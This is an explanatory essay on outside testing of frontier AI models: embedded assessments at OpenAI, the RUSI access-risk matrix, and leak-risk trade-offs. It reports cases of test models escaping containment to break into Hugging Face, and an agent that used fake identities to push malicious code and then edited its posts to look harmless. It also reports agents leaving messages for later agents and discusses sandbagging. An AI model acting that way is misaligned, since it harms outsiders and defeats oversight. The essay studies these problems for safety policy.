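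Better access also doesn't guarantee that a company will act on the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of 179 findings it classed as significant risks, 154 had no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Companies probably ignored fewer than 154, since they may have fixed some problems without saying so, but outsiders can't check those fixes.

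### The pledges of September 2026

These were all tests of models, mostly through an API. In an embedded assessment, the evaluator works inside the developer, with agreed access to its systems and staff. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Charnock and colleagues argue in their September paper that embedding lets evaluators follow up unexpected findings and examine live systems that a company couldn't safely open to remote users.

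METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a leading AI company in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to use AI agents for much of the analysis, and the agents were often unreliable.

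In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed by promising independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Evaluators had wanted this for some time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The timeline supports this, since the models were running in an internal test. A day later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the commitments might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on companies'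 decisions.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its first agreements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models).

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | In the first stage, selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, monitoring systems |
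| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then probably its monitors | In the first phase, checkpoints it can sample from, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, many transcripts |
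| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor them, find faults and check alignment | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |

The scale of these exercises varies. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. That is roughly 500 working days if all six work full-time, compared with about 15 for METR's exercise at Anthropic. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and intends to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment.

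Apollo plans two public reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the publication terms, which let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information but not of a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

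Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms, except that Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish any results about such models. These may well be OpenAI's most capable models. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs, and it will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined.

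Goodfire's work is less like an outside audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Still, Goodfire will analyse the internals of a closed developer's models, which no outside evaluator had reportedly done when Charnock and colleagues surveyed the field in January.

### Do the pilots test dangerous capabilities?

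The pilots are mainly about alignment and monitoring. OpenAI says its initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. METR's terms mention "elicitation experiments", but these are attempts to bring out misbehaviour, whereas a dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do. How well a model can hack, for example, is separate from whether it tries to hack without permission.

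The access lists for Transluce, Apollo's first stage and METR's first phase include checkpoints or models to sample from, transcripts and records, but they don't mention fine-tuning. Fine-tuning revealed most of the hidden ability in the password-lock and unlearning experiments. A capability tester with the same access would gain a good deal from the raw reasoning and the unreleased models, but would still be testing by prompts.

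The pilots could help capability testing indirectly. METR can read transcripts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which rewarded the model for succeeding. Those transcripts may show abilities that an outsider's prompts would miss, at least in subjects such as hacking. If Apollo's pilot found no sign of a model working against its developer in training or internal use, testers would have more reason to trust a low score, since a model that deliberately failed a dangerous-capability test would presumably be working against its developer.

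The September paper by Charnock and colleagues reasonably recommends starting with model alignment and the monitoring and restriction of internal agents, because outsiders can hardly examine these without employee-like access. Dangerous-capability tests mostly require access to the model, so a research API with unscreened fine-tuning and no filters would help testers more than working from OpenAI's offices. Embedding evaluators therefore does little to fix the shortage of fine-tuning access.

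### Is it employee-like access?

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to what an employee has. Because Transluce agreed to the terms, its statement is stronger evidence than a critic's complaint. Limited access is also the main criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scope was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees on an approved list, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

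Interviews matter because employees can point out what an assessor has overlooked. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that by early October, OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff who were involved in the Hugging Face investigation. The three published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissal, and OpenAI replied with a memo and a public statement. Whatever the reasons for the firings, remaining staff may be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

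OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but he concludes that the pilots don't meet Altman's promise. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling commitments under a separate agreement, the White House Accord, and didn't mention the September pledge. He takes this as a sign that the company may be backing away from the pledge.

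The dispute intensified in early December, before the first month was over. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access the company had intended to give, and said discussions were continuing. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access offered was too limited to assess the claims Apollo was meant to check. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said the original terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

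It is too early to say who is right about the scope of the access, since OpenAI may yet widen it. If it stays that narrow, Apollo could hardly answer its question about internal use, which happens after training. The dispute shows the value of letting assessors describe their own limits in public. Otherwise, readers of Apollo's eventual reports might have assumed that a clean result covered everything in the November announcement.

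### Programmes for approved users

A larger group of outsiders gets a different kind of access through programmes for approved users, such as OpenAI's Daybreak, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Google's Fairwind Program. These programmes offer one part of what the January paper calls AL1. Users get a model with fewer restrictions but, at Anthropic at least, not the raw chain of thought.

Approved users could still measure how much the filters lower a model's scores, which ordinary testers can only guess. Suppose an approved security firm ran the same 100 hacking tasks on Claude Mythos 5 and on Claude Fable 5, its filtered version, and Mythos solved 60 while Fable solved 45. With enough repeated runs to rule out chance, the firm could attribute the 15-task difference to the filters and tell other testers roughly how far to correct their Fable scores. The firm would need Anthropic's permission,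 since the programme exists for defensive work. The correction would apply only to tasks of that kind, and biology filters may block far more.

### Academics and contest entrants

Academics and contest entrants mostly don't get this deeper access. They test models after release, too late to help the company decide whether to release them. Few of them are likely to take part in embedded assessments. At OpenAI, Transluce's staff have to pass a review for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and they work on site on OpenAI's devices. Transluce says that embedded assessments can't replace public transparency, and it supports wider access for other researchers.

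Of the four designs, a research API would suit academics best, because a university could vet its own staff and nobody would have to travel. Contests need a simpler design. Entrants could submit their prompts and scaffolds to an organiser, who would run them on a helpful-only model and publish the scores. Without access to that model, entrants would have to develop their scaffolds on the public version or an open-weight model. In biology, the organiser couldn't safely return the transcripts, so entrants would learn little about why an attempt failed. But the contest would measure how well their scaffolds work on the model itself, without its refusals and filters.

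## Could fuller access itself spread the dangerous ability?

Deep access helps testers find a hidden ability by letting them bring it out. A tester who trains away a model's refusals and fine-tunes it on hacking tasks ends up with a more dangerous model than the one customers can buy. The work also gives more people access to training data, transcripts and passwords, any of which could leak. A more direct problem appeared in the summer of 2026, when models under test used their hacking skills on real people and organisations.

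### What can get out

Anyone who copies a closed model's weights can run it without filters, retrain it and pass it on. In 2023, Meta shared LLaMA with approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, leaked onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues, in their RUSI report on outside access, attribute the leak to human and technical errors combined with weak protection.

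A tester may also create a dangerous version of a model by fine-tuning it. On a developer's servers, this version is often the base model plus a small adapter, and a thief who took only the adapter couldn't use it. Testers can fine-tune an open-weight proxy without anyone's permission, but its base model is already public, so anyone who obtained the adapter could run the dangerous version immediately.

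Training data, training methods, prompts and scaffolds can be useful on more than one model. If a few hundred expert demonstrations bring out an ability in the tested model, they may do the same in any open model that partly has it.

Tests also leave behind a record of the model's answers. A biology test on a helpful-only model can produce transcripts full of the advice that the public version's filters are meant to block. A transcript is less dangerous than the model because nobody can ask it follow-up questions, but it is much easier to copy or store in the wrong place.

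Finally, someone could steal the tester's API key or password and get whatever access the tester had. Hurel and colleagues give an example from outside AI testing. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen login tokens from a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and had used them to copy large volumes of customer data.

These leaks differ most in what a developer can do about them afterwards.

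| What leaks | What the developer can still do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| A key or password | Revoke it and check the logs | Answers the thief has already collected |
| A dangerous version on the developer's servers | Delete it | Answers people have already collected |
| Hazardous answers | Ask people to delete them | Copies it doesn't know about |
| Training data and methods | Screen for them on its own service | Their use on open-weight models |
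| A dangerous version of an open-weight model | Ask websites to remove the file | Private copies |
| The closed model's weights | Ask websites to remove the file | Private copies, and anything people train from them |

Even a stolen key does lasting damage if nobody notices the theft. Suppose the key allows 10 million output tokens an hour and the developer revokes it after three days. By then the thief could have collected 720 million tokens, or 72,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each. A total limit of 50 million tokens would have allowed at most 5,000 such answers. A limit on total tokens is therefore nearly as important as the ability to revoke a key.

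### RUSI's access–risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues sort the security risks of outside access into seven categories and rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. They drew on three workshops held between October and December 2025 and on 39 experts, some from frontier AI companies. Google supported the project, though the report carries a disclaimer that its views aren't necessarily Google's.

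The matrix has eight rows, although the report's summary counts six types of access. The rows cover prompting, reading the model's internals, changing them, system settings, training data, evaluation results, connected tools, and the computers that run the model. "Weaponisation" means using the model to cause real harm, and the researchers treat it as a possible outcome of the seven risks.

| Risk | What it means | Prompting | Reading weights and activations | Fine-tuning or editing the model |
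|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Getting a working copy, by taking the weights or by training another model on the outputs | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Learning enough about the training to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Model manipulation | Planting a backdoor, poisoning the model or removing its safety controls | Not rated | Not rated | High |
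| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Getting past the safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Leaking something by mistake | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Someone stealing the tester's login | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Access that stays open after the agreed period | Medium | Not rated | High |
| *Outcome: weaponisation* | Using the model to cause real harm | Medium | Medium | High |

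"High" means the access is a main route to the threat, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access makes the threat meaningfully easier, and "low" means it contributes only a little or indirectly. The ratings are neither probabilities nor estimates of damage. Prompting gets a "high" for jailbreaks because jailbreakers work through prompts, but every paying customer can already send prompts. The rating therefore doesn't measure how much risk one more tester adds, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to let that tester in.

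Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change the model carries the highest overall risk, while prompting and access to evaluation results carry the lowest. This complicates dangerous-capability testing, because fine-tuning, which changes the model, was usually the best way to recover hidden abilities in the experiments described earlier.

However, the matrix puts fine-tuning through a provider's service in the same row as full control of the weights, and the risks are very different. The "medium" rating for theft reflects the danger that someone will take the weights after removing their safety training. A customer of a fine-tuning service can't take the weights, because they never leave the provider. The researchers also warn that manipulation affects everyone who later uses the model, but the public model doesn't change if the developer gives each tester a separate tuned copy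 and deletes it afterwards. On a well-designed research API, the main remaining risks would be stolen logins, leaked answers and access left on by mistake.

The ratings are also based on little evidence about outside testing. Hurel and colleagues describe some of the threats as hypothetical and take their examples from a wide range of cases, including a Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets and a criminal chatbot built on an open model. LLaMA is the clearest case of a leak caused by giving outsiders research access. The researchers call their ratings indicative and expect them to change as more evaluations produce data.

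### The controls it proposes

For each risk, the report lists technical, procedural and contractual controls. Developers are responsible for all of the technical controls and share most of the others with evaluators.

To prevent theft, it recommends secure enclaves, environments that block exports, logs of each session, and contracts that require testers to destroy the data afterwards. Evaluators should have rules for storing, sending and retaining transcripts to reduce the danger from leaked answers. It also recommends hardware security keys for logins, the fewest permissions the work needs, and a check of the evaluator's security before access begins. Keys should expire automatically, and someone should look for dormant accounts when a project ends.

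Other proposals would require evaluators to report a dangerous capability to the developer within an agreed number of hours of finding it. In return, contracts could protect good-faith research from legal liability, much as the 2024 safe harbour proposal would have.

Most of these measures are ordinary computer security, and they would cost a large evaluator little compared with the evaluation itself. But a university group might struggle to pass a security assessment or pay for locked-down machines. Unless someone else provided the secure environment, the controls would tend to concentrate deep access in a few established firms.

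The controls also focus on what people do, deliberately or by accident, though Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that a model may misbehave by itself. In their matrix, a test environment's connection to outside tools and networks is a problem mainly because an attacker could use it to reach the model. Two months after they published the report, models under test were using such connections to reach other people.

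### When the model under test attacks outsiders

The best-known incident is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which started inside OpenAI. According to CSIS, the models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then gained higher privileges and moved from system to system.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, with seven models and 122 runs. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

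Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. AISI found no such actions in 44 runs of five other models, but that is too few runs per model to show that any of them was safe.

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

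Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these, so the 122 runs were not fully independent, and 9 in 43 is a poor estimate of how often a fresh Mythos 5 agent would do this. Material left over from one test can also help the next model complete it, which would make that model's capability score too high.

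AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within the rules. No one had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, or was monitoring the evaluation as it ran. The activity lasted from July 25 to 28. AISI noticed it only when its security team saw traffic going through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and then shut everything down within about an hour. These mistakes don't fully explain the behavior, because some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

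AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, and none of them tried to break out of the isolated machines they ran on. OpenAI disclosed a third incident, which was closer to an accident. Irregular, one of its outside testers, had been running hacking puzzles that were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration mistake left them connected. The made-up target in one puzzle shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real site, which it treated as part of the exercise. The programmer Willison (2026), who quoted OpenAI's account on his blog, had by then created a tag for accidental cyberattacks.

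Irregular was also the testing firm involved in incidents with Anthropic's and Meta's models, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*. When several developers send their models to the same trusted contractor, one mistake by that firm can affect them all. Using more contractors would mean each mistake affected fewer developers, but would put models and passwords in more places.

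None of these accounts mentions outsiders with weights or fine-tuning. AISI's agents had the kind of access that Charnock and colleagues put in their lowest level, with filters off and nothing more. The incidents are better evidence about the networks that tests run on than about how much access testers should have to a model. But they also matter for deeper access, because fine-tuning a model to hack better would make the same mistakes more dangerous.

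### The pause and the new controls

AISI stopped the evaluations and later paused all its highest-risk cyber work. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had made three promised changes by October 1 and could resume most of its evaluations, after a pause of about two months. Internet access now needs a specific justification and has tighter controls. Monitoring during an evaluation can flag or block actions outside its scope. AISI also reviewed its test design and added checks that each task is set up correctly and can be solved as intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work.

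As AISI (2026) explained later in October, the principle behind the changes is that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This principle also suits tests of possible sandbagging, where the tester can't assume the model will behave well.

Tighter controls can make a test less realistic. A real attacker can use the whole internet, so a model limited to a short list of approved sites may score lower than it would in an attacker's hands. CSIS accepts this loss of realism and argues that, after the recent containment failures, safe tests should not try to reproduce critical real-world settings perfectly. So far the loss doesn't seem to have hidden the main hacking result, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still solved AISI's hardest range, presumably at least partly under the new controls. A model that could only just solve the range might have failed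 because of them.

Anthropic responded by pausing outside cyber evaluations of its models, and briefly paused its own. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks*, the internal tests soon resumed with new protections, but the company had not said when outside tests would resume.

### How much leak risk is worth accepting?

Refusing deeper access doesn't stop dangerous abilities from spreading. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that open models trained only on answers that a model's safeguards allowed recovered about 40% of the performance gap in a hazardous domain. It is therefore useful to compare the extra risk from deep access with the extra dangerous abilities that testers find by using it.

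Let p be the chance that a model has a dangerous ability. Prompting finds the ability, if it exists, with probability d_prompt, and deep access finds it with probability d_deep. Each time a test finds the ability, the developer averts harm H by adding safeguards or delaying the release. Deep access brings an extra chance q of a leak, which does harm L. Deep access is worthwhile when

p × (d_deep − d_prompt) × H > q × L

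or, after dividing both sides by L,

q < p × (d_deep − d_prompt) × (H / L)

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of models have the ability, and that prompting finds it 50% of the time while deep access finds it 90% of the time. Deep access then raises the chance that a model has the ability and testing finds it by 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.08. If a leak does three times as much harm as a detection averts, deep access is worthwhile as long as it adds less than 0.08 / 3, or about 2.7 percentage points, to the risk of a leak.

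Of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the ability. Prompting would find 100 of them and deep access would find 180, which is 80 more. Since one leak cancels out three detections, about 27 leaks per 1,000 models would cancel out the whole benefit.

The limit changes a lot with the inputs. The table keeps the 20% and the 90% and varies the other two numbers.

| How often prompting finds the ability | Leak does the same harm as a detection averts | Three times the harm | Ten times the harm |
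|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 14% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| 50% of the time | 8% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| 80% of the time | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

If prompting already finds most abilities, as it may in hacking, there is little reason to risk a serious leak by giving outsiders deeper access. The case for deeper access is stronger in subjects such as biology, where refusals and filters block much of what prompting could reveal. But a helpful-only model would remove some of these barriers without fine-tuning, so in those subjects full access should be compared with prompting a helpful-only model.

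The type of leak matters as much. A developer can revoke a stolen key, so the theft might do a tenth of the harm that a detection averts. In that case, the limit on that risk is 80% using the middle row's figures. The same calculation for leaked weights could easily give a limit below 1%. A research API with fine-tuning could therefore be worth offering even if the developer would be right to refuse a copy of the weights.

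The formula also assumes that a leak does the same harm whether or not the model has the dangerous ability. If a leak matters only when the ability is there, the 20% applies to both sides and cancels out, and the limit rises to 0.4 / 3, or about 13%. But a finding averts harm only if the company acts on it, so the limit falls from 2.7% to 1.3% if companies act on half of the findings. The Belfer Center found no specific public response to most of the significant risks that evaluators reported, so half may be too high.

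### The inputs nobody knows

Nobody knows how likely a new model is to have a given dangerous ability, which is what the test is supposed to discover. The detection rates are equally uncertain. Experiments on locked and unlearned models, mostly small ones, measured how much of a hidden score each method recovered, not how often it would catch a real ability in a frontier model. The auditing game came closer to measuring that, but five models are far too few to estimate either rate.

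There is no published leak rate for outside evaluations either. Even if AISI had assessed all 30 of its models between 2023 and 2025 without a leak, the true rate could still be as high as 10% by the rule of three. Ruling out a rate above 2.7% would take about 110 evaluations without a leak, all with the same kind of access. Hurel and colleagues note that companies disclose few incidents, so an outsider couldn't count the leaks with any confidence.

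Each additional evaluator working on a model raises the risk of a leak. If each has a 0.5% chance of causing one, five have a 2.5% chance and six have a 3% chance, which is just over the limit in the main example. The sixth would also make fewer new discoveries. This is a reason to have a few evaluators share one secure environment instead of building six, although a flaw in that environment would expose everyone's work.

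The harm from a leak depends on how long the stolen model stays ahead of the models anyone can download. In hacking, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months, so leaked weights might give attackers a similar head start. That could still be very damaging, since defenders need those months to fix their software. Nobody has a comparable figure for biology, and a leaked model may matter for much longer if its developer has knowledge or training data that open developers lack.

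### Security as a reason and as an excuse

Security is a good reason to limit some kinds of access. States want frontier models, and a small non-profit presumably can't defend a copy of the weights as well as the company that trained them. Nobody can recall leaked weights, so one evaluator's mistake could cancel out the benefit of years of testing. Evaluators have had failures too, since two of the incidents described above happened in tests run by outside organisations, including a government institute whose main job is AI security.

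The OpenAI incident weakens the argument that testing is safer inside the company, since the models broke out of OpenAI's own environment. An outside tester with strict network controls could well run the tests more safely. The incidents are a reason to require good containment from all testers, including developers.

The other concern is that companies use security as a reason to avoid scrutiny. Hurel and colleagues cite research showing that access policies vary widely, with some companies fairly open and others giving outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. Companies with similar models should face similar threats, so the variation suggests that something besides security affects their decisions. Hurel and colleagues also cite a warning that overly strict policies could concentrate power and stifle critical research. Their first recommendation is that security concerns should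 not get in the way of safety-critical evaluation, which is notable because a developer supported the project.

"Security" can refer to public harm or to a company's commercial losses. RUSI's categories of theft and reconstruction include competitors among the main threats. If a rival copies a model's architecture, the company loses money, but the public may be no worse off. In the break-even calculation, L should count only harm to the public. Suppose public harm is three times the harm a detection averts, and the company adds commercial losses worth seven times the averted harm. The limit on leak risk then falls from 2.7% to 0.8%, and the company will turn down testing that would benefit everyone else. The company should state its legitimate interest in trade secrets separately, because a contract or a payment can compensate for lost business but can't do much about a leaked weapon recipe.

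It is more useful to ask whether a particular limit prevents a particular leak than whether a company's concern is sincere. Refusing to hand over a model's weights clearly does. Refusing to run a vetted tester's fine-tuning job on the company's own servers prevents much less, and a spending limit and a locked-down copy of the model would remove most of the remaining risk. Withholding log-probabilities from the public makes a model harder to copy, but that reason hardly applies to a contractor with a capped account. Giving evaluators a week instead of a month leaves less time for someone to steal a password, but automatic expiry and monitoring would reduce that risk while interfering much less with the test.

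A pause is easier to judge if the organisation says what would end it. AISI listed three changes, made them and resumed most of its work. Anthropic had good reason to pause cyber tests by outsiders after its own incidents. But if it restarts its internal tests without giving outsiders a date or conditions for resuming theirs, they can't tell whether they are waiting for a security fix or for permission.
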